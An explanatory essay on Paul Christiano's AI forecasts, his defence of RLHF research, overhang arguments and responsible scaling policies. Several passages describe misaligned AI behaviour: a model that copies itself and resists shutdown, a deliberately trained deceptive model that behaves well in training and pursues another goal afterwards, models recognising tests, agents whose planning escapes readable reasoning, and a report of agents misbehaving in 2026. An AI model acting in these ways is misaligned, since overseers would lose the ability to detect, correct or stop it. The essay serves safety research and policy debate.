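In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level. OpenAI's system, an experimental language model, scored 35 out of 42, according to the company. Christiano conceded, and the prediction market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour on 9 December. The 4% forecast held up better, since neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025. A Google system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the problem that counted that year was problem 3, which the system did not solve.

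### How much should one gold medal change?

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. Anyone who had trusted their views equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much as Christiano's, which raises their confidence in it from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and their confidence in his view would have risen only from 50% to about 52%.

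This calculation treats the bet as a clean test of two theories, and Christiano soon withdrew his suggestion that people follow it. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. One reader proposed giving Yudkowsky 1.05 times the weight instead of twice. Yudkowsky had also considered a gold medal unlikely. Another reader had put the chance at 30% beforehand, and by the same calculation should gain almost as much weight relative to Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky gained relative to Christiano.

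Christiano had written that if he lost the bet, he expected to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, roughly doubling the odds of each. But he also gave reasons why the bet was a poor test of his main argument. Few companies had invested much in theorem proving, so a jump there would not count against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was also hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate.

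The medal seems to be better evidence about timing than about suddenness. AI reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold a year later, which is rapid progress but not a sudden jump. In his note on the market, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also attributed his missed forecast to his tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and to Yudkowsky having picked the forecast he most disagreed with.

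### From a Dyson sphere by 2040 to superintelligence within a year

Christiano's best-known timeline comes from his October 2023 interview with Patel, who asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that collects a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean having roughly a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave a 15% chance that such an AI would exist by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

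He said these were old numbers he hadn't revisited for six or nine months. They match his June 2022 estimates for a singularity, so he may have been repeating figures from before ChatGPT. When he worked through the question again during the interview, he got something closer to 60% by 2040. He said he had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection.

For 2030, he started from the time needed to build so much. He thought AI would have to be doing human jobs by about 2027, which left three or four years. He imagined a system trained with about 100,000 times as much effective computing power as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time (effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms). He gave it perhaps a 50% chance of being smart enough to do people's jobs and, if it was, perhaps another 50% chance that companies could use it without first collecting a lot of data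 and reorganising their work. That gives 25%, which he lowered further because companies might not build such a system in time or might slow down, deliberately or otherwise.

Patel suggested that making models bigger would obviously make them smarter. Christiano agreed but said this did not show how big they had to be. Researchers could measure how well a model predicted text, but had no good way to estimate from that how much research it could do. He preferred to spread his probability fairly evenly over the coming years.

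In November 2026, Christiano told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. This is easier to reach than a Dyson sphere, but he had estimated that only about two years would separate AI that does human jobs from a Dyson sphere, so superintelligence in November 2027 could lead to one by about the end of 2029. His earlier 15% by 2030, spread evenly, came to about 2.5% a year, less than a tenth of the 33% he now gave for a single year.

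One reason for the change was the mathematics results of autumn 2026. Constantin reports that he also cited a finding by METR, which had just published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Other forecasters reacted to the same assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at just under 50%. He complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, and that some were overreacting.

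Most forecasters, like Christiano, had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also predicted too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

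### Research that speeds itself up

The argument for an intelligence explosion is much older than Christiano's version. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) recounts how the mathematician I. J. Good made it in 1964. Good wrote that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines.

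In his September 2026 statement, Christiano applied this to companies that have fully automated AI research. When their AI researchers find a better algorithm, the company can run more of these researchers, or smarter ones, on the same chips, so the next improvement comes sooner. He cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months.

The loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because the easiest improvements come first. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the amount of research AI can do. Progress then accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more, even with no humans involved. For example, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the last. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the next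 takes 125% as long.

The same model shows what it would take for six months to bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2017, it has doubled about 14 times, or roughly every seven and a half months. Repeating those doublings in six months at a constant speed would require research to go 18 times as fast. But if the feedback loop makes each doubling take 75% as long as the last, the first can take about six and a half weeks, so research only has to start at about five times its current speed.

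These numbers are invented, and the model breaks down a few days later, when the doublings become infinitely fast. Something would have to stop them before then, and it might do so much earlier. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better algorithms do not produce more chips. If half of a research project's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. Christiano wrote that the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that the loop "might be strong enough" to overcome both problems. He believed six months of such progress would result in superintelligence.

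### Does this concede Yudkowsky's point?

Christiano's view already included this loop. In the 2021 discussions, he described an AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. He said it might take another six months to double the speed again, and then three. He expected a slow takeoff to lead up to that stage, and things to move very quickly afterwards.

Events so far have matched several of Christiano's predictions. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any catastrophe. He also expected AI to automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky thought AI doing all of that research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. AI development in 2026 is increasingly automated, which is very different from powerful AI first appearing as a strange prototype that nobody has used for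 anything.

Christiano also expected companies to invest huge sums in AI before it became dangerous, with company valuations rising sharply and intense competition for chips. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. Christiano was wrong about the chip designer Nvidia, which he expected to lose its high profit margins and fall behind other AI companies. In 2024 it became the most valuable company in the world.

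Christiano's prediction looks much worse under the economic definition. World output grew by only about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, so it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years to the end of 2028. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and the economy doubled the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. It could still be slow if the economy took longer to respond, for example by growing 7% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 50% in 2029 before doubling in 2030.

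If people lost control before then, the growth figures would hardly matter. Several readers had long argued that the point of no return could come before growth sped up. Mowshowitz separates the time until an AI has some ability from the time until it changes the physical world. The 2026 interview covers why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of gap between AI's abilities and its revenue.

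Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying in that interview that he was "generally very happy with many" of his past AI predictions. Mowshowitz himself comments that progress was faster than anyone predicted, even those who expected it to be fast. Both can be right, because Christiano described well how AI would develop, with large companies improving it step by step and AI taking over more of the research, but he expected this to take much longer.

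He has moved towards Yudkowsky on how much time people will have once AI is powerful. In 2021 he estimated that when AI matched human output, its impact would take about a year to double, and he rejected the idea that this might take weeks. In 2026 he thought nine years of algorithmic progress could happen in six months. More efficient algorithms do not raise AI's impact by the same factor, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But in 2018 he argued that people would have years to study very powerful AI before anyone built something stronger, and he now thinks they may have only months.

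This doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's explanation. He had expected a sudden jump because some small change might produce general intelligence, perhaps in a prototype with no commercial use. In Christiano's scenario, ordinary improvements are enough. They add up until AI can do the research, which then speeds up further improvement. If diminishing returns or a shortage of chips slow this feedback loop enough, the same ordinary improvements would lead to the slower takeoff he described in 2018.

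## Does alignment research speed up dangerous AI?

Alignment research might bring very powerful AI closer, which is a drawback if people will have only months to study such AI. An AI that does what its users want is worth more to them, so its developer earns more and can spend more on the next one. Critics have made this charge most often against RLHF, Christiano's best-known work. He answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

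### Why he wanted to build the simple version first

Since 2015 Christiano had thought that training on human judgements was the simplest plausible way to align an AI, though he expected problems once AI could fool its judges. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to rejected the idea because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in those later problems.

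Christiano argued that somebody had to get the simple version, RLHF, working before anyone could study its failures. Few people will listen to a warning about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built it. More ambitious methods, such as debate, need the same machinery. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate.

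Christiano first considered using simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, and Irving's team finished one in 2019.

The head start was less useful than he had hoped. In the comments, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the most compelling argument that his work had achieved little was that safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and used RLHF once other people had developed it.

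### A few days or a few months?

Christiano thought other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. In January 2023 he believed its commercial value was still small, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that the work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about four days).

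One reader objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it could not have done any good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. But then getting RLHF sooner is both the benefit and the harm. His defence works only if safety researchers gained more from having RLHF early than companies did, and the disappointing follow-up research makes that less clear.

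Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. He wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to talk to and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved. They would probably have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out. He added that if people gave every important product, discovery and business decision this much credit for AI investment, the total would far exceed all the variation in that investment.

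The disagreement shrank once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting spending inside large companies. His $10 billion was therefore 2–5% of the total, a share Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka said eight to sixteen, partly because he thought the extra money went more directly towards AGI. He also gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

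Two pieces of evidence appeared within weeks. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any previous consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. Then Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. A different commenter blamed poor training data, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much as Sydney.

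The user numbers show that ChatGPT mattered a great deal, but not that RLHF was the reason. One commenter suggested a plausible way to reconcile the two views, which is that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly, as Christiano had seen in direct comparisons, but do much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about the worst things it might say. If the commenter is right, Christiano underestimated RLHF's commercial importance, even if other people would soon have developed it.

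Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that some of them had helped train language models at all. He also rejected the charge that RLHF hides problems, because researchers can still train models without it, or have weak supervisors train a model and stronger ones check the results. He thought that without RLHF, companies would hide the same faults with cruder methods.

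Later that year he accepted a broader version of the criticism in his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023). He said that getting AI to do what people want is part of what makes the technology work, so alignment research adds to every other harm from AI. For example, it could help a dictator rule without many people's cooperation. But he thought it would be "crazy" to hold back alignment before holding back the other things that make AI powerful. He guessed the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, though he was not sure.

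Patel did not understand the calculation, since one benefit of slowing AI is that it leaves more time for alignment research. Christiano said that if this were the only reason to slow down, alignment research could never do net harm. That claim is too strong, because a technique that saves researchers one month of work but brings dangerous AI two months closer leaves them with less time overall. Christiano thought the actual tradeoff was much more favourable, and that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

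### What is an overhang?

An overhang is unused capacity that builds up while something holds progress back and later allows a sudden jump. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created one, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they realised their mistake.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when companies train models with 1,000 times as much computing power as today, and the amount they can afford grows tenfold every two years. Now suppose they agree not to go beyond today's level for four years. The effect of this pause depends on whether chip factories keep running.

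| Year | No pause | Pause, but chip production continues | Pause in chip production too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 8 | | | 100 |
| 10 | | | 1,000 |

If chip production continues, the danger still arrives in year 6. People get two more years with today's models but lose the two years they would have had with models ten times as large, and model size then jumps a hundredfold. If chip production stops as well, the danger arrives four years later, and people still get time with the intermediate models.

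Christiano told Patel that a pause would be harmful on balance if companies kept making chips and building data centres to use afterwards. He thought they were unlikely to do this, because Nvidia needs customers. He guessed that if AI progress had generally been slowed by one year in 2023, faster progress later would cancel half of that delay, or perhaps two-thirds.

### When is a delay worth having?

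A delay can still be useful if faster progress later cancels part of it, depending on when people can make best use of their time. Let *c* be the fraction of the delay that they lose later, and *v* the value of a year close to the danger compared with a year now. A one-year slowdown adds a year now and removes *c* years later, so its value in present years is

1 − *cv*

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), Christiano put *c* at about 0.5 for language-model agents. He guessed that a day with very powerful AI would be worth at least two ordinary days, because researchers could study failures like the ones they feared. With *v* = 2 the formula gives zero, which is consistent with his describing himself as ambivalent about slowing progress on agents. By October he favoured slowing AI in general, which implies that *v* was below 1.5 if *c* was two-thirds.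 This fits his explanation that governments had started to prepare and could now make better use of the time.

As the danger gets closer, "now" and "later" become the same period, and *v* falls towards 1. Any delay is then worth having unless all of it is lost. So Christiano could defend his work from 2017 to 2020 and still ask companies in November 2026 to stop improving their algorithms. Patel reports that Christiano wanted this pause to last until companies could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano's own objection still applies, though, because an overhang would build up if companies kept buying chips.

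Others still argue for waiting to pause. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible. It wants to use the time to negotiate with China and to show that the United States is serious. Negotiators do not need a more powerful AI to study, so a year's pause may be as useful for this purpose now as later.

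The overhang argument does not justify speeding up AI in general. Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. He thought *c* was positive for software and well below zero for computing hardware. Even for agents, he was open to any value from 0 to 0.9.

Some people think early progress has the opposite effect, because success attracts funding for further progress. Christiano knew of this view but had not seen a good argument for it. Events since then give it some support. AI spending was still rising steeply three years after ChatGPT, and by September 2026 he thought there was a meaningful risk of losing control within a year. If ChatGPT had used up progress that would otherwise have come later, there was little sign of a resulting slowdown by then. But nobody can know whether, without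 ChatGPT, spending would have started later and risen even faster.

One reader asked why people had to rush forward after a delay, since they could collectively decide not to. An overhang makes a jump possible, but somebody still has to choose to make it. That choice is much more likely if a pause ends on a fixed date than if it ends when developers can show that the next step is safe.

### Should the public know what AI can do?

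Christiano wrote the July 2023 essay at the request of ARC Evals, which was deciding how much to publish about its tests of AI agents. He wanted the team to share its tasks, its results and frank descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He accepted that this might reveal small improvements in how to build agents.

Christiano thought keeping models' abilities secret was more dangerous than publishing them. A developer that underestimates its model may not protect it from theft, or may wrongly assume that it cannot recognise a test. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can do. People who build models already know a good deal about their abilities from using them, so publication mostly informs everyone else. His wild guess was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, and he thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk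 by tens of percent.

However, Christiano strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way to make AI safer, since companies would improve them anyway. He also thought a small group should not publish against the consensus of people who had considered the risks, and said that majority opposition in a relevant community would make him more sceptical. When ARC Evals published some of its work that August, it left out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

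One reader worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a dangerous capability evaluation, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Another reader thought the most important question was whether somebody else would have built the same thing anyway. Testers who copy an agent that hobbyists are about to build add little danger, but they may add more if they build a better one.

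Christiano worried less about speeding up agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. The agents of 2023 worked in written steps that people could read, and each step was roughly what a person might have approved. Habryka expected this to change as developers trained agents directly on long tasks with reinforcement learning, and more of the agents' planning happened where nobody could read it. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than the one RLHF had made.

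Habryka was right about the training, which by September 2026 had become one of Christiano's main reasons for concern. The written reasoning remained useful, as Christiano had predicted, but readers still argued about how much of a model's thinking it would reveal. One pointed to odd passages in the reasoning of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another cited experiments in which models struggled to combine even two facts reliably without writing out the steps.

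This weakens his argument for being relaxed about agents, but not his argument for publishing what they can do, which he said was sufficient by itself. Outsiders learned only after a delay how badly OpenAI's agents had misbehaved in 2026, which supports the argument for publishing. Publication helps less if the tests are poor, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected.

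### Could polite chatbots discredit alignment?

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022), Christiano also worried that companies would use alignment research to make extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots. Users who found these frustrating might turn against alignment as a whole, including the work meant to stop AI from killing everyone.

He said alignment lets developers choose how their AI behaves but does not determine what they choose. One company could allow sexual content or political opinions and another could forbid them. As an alignment researcher, he did not want to take sides on such questions. He wanted to influence only whether developers deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

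Some commenters showed the confusion Christiano feared. One reader asked whether anyone still cared about extinction, or whether alignment was now about making sure ChatGPT didn't oppose abortion. Another said that AI developers did not share his values, so an AI aligned with them would definitely not do what he wanted, while an unaligned one might. Christiano answered that people with different values can still make products you like, and usually do.

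Safety measures can also increase the number of people who can train AI, though the example here is only an anecdote. A commenter said that when Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, many users were angry and decided that they had to train their own models. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four high-end AI chips for this purpose.

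A more serious objection was that alignment could help a few companies or governments concentrate power. One reader asked why researchers did not work on AI that serves the values of humanity as a whole. Christiano did not think it plausible that a technique could align AI with all of humanity but not with some smaller group. He advised people who fear what others will do with AI to oppose those uses, or AI development itself, instead of hoping that nobody learns to control it.

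In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper agreed about the risk of a backlash but objected to treating work on preventing extinction as separate from work on present harms. Christiano accepted that some near-term uses of alignment might be as important as anything else an altruist could work on, but he wanted to be open about his own reasons so that nobody misunderstood his priorities.

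The public has trouble seeing this distinction when the same method serves both purposes. Christiano developed RLHF as a first step towards controlling much more powerful systems, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT polite. One reader suggested that OpenAI should state clearly in ChatGPT that the model follows the preferences of raters OpenAI selected. Annoyed users could then blame OpenAI, and might still want to align their own models.

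## Why did he support responsible scaling policies?

In 2023 Christiano asked AI companies to promise to pause development under stated conditions. Each company would publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP) stating which AI capabilities it could handle safely and when it would pause until its protections improved. Few people in power wanted to stop AI development that autumn, but Christiano hoped more of them would agree on which conditions should make them stop later.

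### How an RSP works

The basic description is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the team published in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. The team thanked Christiano for much of the content and design of the idea. By "scaling" it meant any increase in what an AI system can do, whether from a larger model, new tools or further training, so a company could not get around its policy by improving an old model instead of building a new one. A good policy would answer five questions:

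- Limits: which test results would show that going further is, or might well be, unsafe?
- Protections: which of the company's current safeguards are necessary to contain the risk?
- Evaluation: how will the company catch early signs that a model is approaching the limits?
- Response: if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot improve quickly, is the company prepared to stop making its AI more capable?
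- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the company is keeping to the policy, criticise it, and see changes to it coming?

One of METR's examples is biological weapons. Making one that could start a pandemic takes expertise, which a capable enough language model could give to anyone who asked. METR uses a made-up company to show what a policy would require.

Suppose the company asks biologists to write 20 tasks that stand in for the difficult steps. Under its policy, a model that passes at least 10 counts as dangerous. The company runs the test each time the effective computing power behind its models has grown fourfold. The model it tests in January passes 3 tasks, so work continues, but the one it tests in September passes 12.

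The policy now requires two protections. The company must ensure that nobody, including its own staff, can get the model to help with a weapon. It must also keep malicious people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the restrictions that prevent such help. If the restrictions failed, the company could not use the model at all, even internally. In this case the restrictions work, but the security team needs another eight months. The company guards the weights as well as it can and trains no more models with this ability until the security work is finished.

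The company could have avoided the pause by starting that work eight months earlier. Christiano wanted RSPs to encourage companies to start early, and he wrote that the goal was to avoid ever reaching the point of pausing. He told Patel in 2023 that a company could also raise its limit before any model reached it, as long as it improved its protections first.

The limit has to be well below the point at which models become dangerous, because a company tests only at intervals. Suppose it tests each time effective computing power grows fourfold, and that models become dangerous at 100 units but start to fail the test at 50. The company tests at 48 units and finds nothing. By its next test, at 192, it has already built a dangerous model. It can be sure of catching the problem in time only if models start to fail the test at 25 units or below.

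A commenter on Christiano's October 2023 essay, who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's policy, invited critics to argue that fourfold intervals were too wide. The commenter also thought it important to count a model as passing a task if it succeeded in only 10% of attempts. This rule makes sense for tasks that people can retry, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

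METR's other example is a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Criminals or hostile states could use it as a computer worm that also tricks people. With help from even a few humans, it might be impractical to shut down. If a company found this ability before its security was good enough, it might restrict the model to extremely secure settings or stop further development.

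METR knew of no adequate protection against some AI abilities. If an AI could cause human extinction, or could speed the arrival of such an AI by automating AI research, a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause. But Christiano told Patel he did not know whether companies should treat automated research as a danger in itself or concentrate on the weapons and cyberattacks it might lead to. He said Anthropic's policy left that question for later and used, as an early warning, a test of how well a model worked on its own.

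### What would show that a very capable AI is safe?

Security and filters mainly guard against people misusing a model. A policy also has to specify what would make a company comfortable with a model that might itself try to take over. Christiano told Patel what he would want to see for a human-level model.

The company would first need strong security and internal controls that prevent a few employees from changing how the model works and that also hold up against the model itself. These steps deal with most of the risk from weights stored on a server. If thousands of businesses then used the model, the company would also need evidence that its copies would not all do something very harmful at the same time one day.

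He suggested that a company could test the model in many situations where it might cause harm, including ones where a robot rebellion seems to be starting. To show that these tests were realistic, the company could train a copy of the model to tell them apart from real use. If even that copy could not tell the difference, good behaviour in the tests would be some evidence of good behaviour in real use. Christiano expected this method to fail once models became capable enough.

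The other kind of evidence would come from trying to create a deceptive AI on purpose. Researchers could train a model to make as many paperclips as possible over the next five days, teach it everything about how its training works, and then train it to collect apples. If the model's goal was still to make paperclips, it would have reason to collect apples during training and go back to paperclips afterwards. If researchers could not produce this behaviour even under ideal conditions, that would be somewhat reassuring. If they could, which he thought more likely, they would have an example for testing ways to detect and fix it.

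Christiano said that a company would probably need new science to make this case. An RSP can therefore require strong evidence of alignment before a company goes further, but it cannot yet specify exactly what evidence would be enough.

### The argument of October 2023

Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) starts from the premise that AI developers were not ready for very powerful AI. They did not understand it well enough to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and their security was not good enough even to train such systems safely. He thought development should pause at some point unless their protections improved, and that in an ideal world the safest choice would have been to pause immediately.

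But he thought the risk from 2023 models was low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue developing AI if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to greater risk. The commenter who had helped with Anthropic's tests agreed that this was defensible for one company, but did not think it was sensible for the world. The commenter thought there was perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and further training could already overcome the main limitations of existing models.

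Christiano also thought a company should publish its plan. AI might continue to improve quickly, so a vague promise to be safer later was not enough. A specific policy would give employees, governments and the public something to criticise. It would also create urgency inside the company, because staff would know what they had to finish before the company could continue, and make a pause more likely if that work was late.

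He judged Anthropic's policy, the first from a major developer, by this standard. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. Christiano liked that Anthropic had named specific test results that would move it to ASL-3. He thought this threshold had a well over 90% chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe. He also liked the stated security goal for ASL-3, that terrorists and criminals would be unlikely to be able to steal the model weights and that even states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would have to publish a board-approved definition of ASL-4 before going beyond ASL-3.

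He objected that the tests were very rough, that nobody had yet worked out how to audit the security, and that Anthropic's board could change the policy without independent oversight. The requirements for ASL-4 were also preliminary. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

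Christiano was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because he was a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board. But his published criticisms were specific, and he said he would have preferred a lower threshold.

Christiano wrote in the essay that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, nobody would supervise them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. METR's statement was less clear about this at first. The original version, reposted as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward". After readers worried that this made RSPs sound like a substitute for laws, the team revised the statement to say that voluntary commitments would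 probably not be enough.

Christiano expected RSPs to make good regulation more likely. He thought companies would learn which tests and protections were practical, governments could use what they learned, and more people would accept that developing AI safely might require serious precautions. He said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they made good regulation less likely.

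This was one of the most important premises in his argument and the one he knew least about. He admitted that he was not a policy expert and relied partly on the impressions of people who were. He had also mostly seen RSPs discussed where the likely alternative was less action. An RSP would do more harm if it took the place of a strict law that was otherwise about to pass.

A commenter thought that people who trusted Anthropic would see RSPs as a step towards real limits, that cynics would see only a show of safety, and that there was little more to say until it became clear who was right. Christiano replied that the outcome did not depend so much on whether companies meant well, because outsiders could immediately start comparing policies, pointing out gaps and pressing for improvements or laws. His reply addresses the cynics' concern only if outsiders have some power over the companies.

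### Where does the tenfold figure come from?

Christiano wrote that a very good responsible scaling policy, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. His reasons were that he expected to see stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then probably lead companies either to manage the risk or to pause when their protections were clearly inadequate.

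Both the tests and the response to them have to work very well. If the tests give a warning in 95% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and people respond successfully to 95% of those warnings, they prevent about 90% of catastrophes (0.95 × 0.95), a tenfold reduction. If they respond successfully to only half of those warnings, they prevent less than half of the catastrophes. Christiano was mainly worried about the response, and wrote in the comments that almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers after they had appeared.

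One commenter found the tenfold claim "wild". He thought alignment might be so hard that a pause of a few years would make little difference, and guessed that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that a very good RSP, as he meant it, would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He also imagined governments enforcing the policy internationally and using export controls against countries that refused to take part.

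He expected such a pause to increase investment in safety. If a $10 trillion industry had stopped for years over safety concerns, he thought society might put about a thousand times more effort into the problem than at the low end. If people still could not solve it, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that they could hold off AI development for many years, until other technologies or better institutions arrived.

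Another reader argued that regulation can have large effects, citing Wikipedia figures that put the rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States, and about 22 times lower in the United States than in India. The doubtful commenter accepted that regulation could do more than he had assumed, but raised his estimate of the risk reduction only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. He was much less confident than Christiano that people could tell when a system near or above human level was safe, even after great effort. Christiano replied that the standards needed to identify more than 90% of unsafe systems, not classify every system correctly.

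So the tenfold figure is an estimate of what the idea could achieve if governments made it binding almost everywhere. That would take a great deal of political will, though Christiano thought it would take less than a global moratorium. He gave no number for what the companies' own promises would achieve in 2023, saying only that they would reduce risk "meaningfully".

The figure also leaves out some of the ways he thought people could ruin the future. When a reader asked about the dangers beyond AI takeover that he had listed in April 2023, he replied that an RSP would not address them and that very few AI policies would. If a very good RSP cut his 22% estimate for takeover to 2.2% and changed nothing else, his 46% estimate for a ruined future would fall to about 26%.

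Christiano was uneasy about the name for a similar reason. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a tenfold reduction still leaves 1%, and he thought people could reasonably complain that companies imposing that risk on everyone are not being responsible. He thought it good for companies to claim to be acting responsibly and to face criticism if they could not defend the claim, but bad if the name made people feel safer than they were.

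### Why people who disagree might sign the same promise

METR hoped that RSPs would win support both from people who thought AI might soon kill everyone and from people who thought it was far too early to worry. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies could adopt such commitments without agreeing that major risks were imminent. They only had to agree that certain situations would require certain protections.

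People who disagree about the risk can support the same conditional promise to pause. Suppose a year's pause would cost a company $10 billion. A sceptical executive thinks there is a 5% chance that its models will reach the dangerous threshold before the protections are ready, while a worried colleague puts the chance at 80%. The sceptic opposes pausing now, which would cost the full $10 billion. But by the sceptic's estimate, a promise to pause only if the protections aren't ready in time has an expected cost of $500 million, which may be worth paying for better relations with regulators and staff. The colleague can support the same promise because they think it will probably take effect.

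The sceptic, however, agreed to the promise largely because it seemed unlikely to cost anything. If a model does reach the threshold, the company will have a $10 billion incentive to question the test. The promise is therefore much stronger if the company has fixed the test in advance and outsiders can see the result.

Ambiguous evidence causes trouble even if everybody is honest. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line dividing low risk from high. Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a promise to pause depending on what rivals do is not strictly easier to get from a company than a plain pause, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do.

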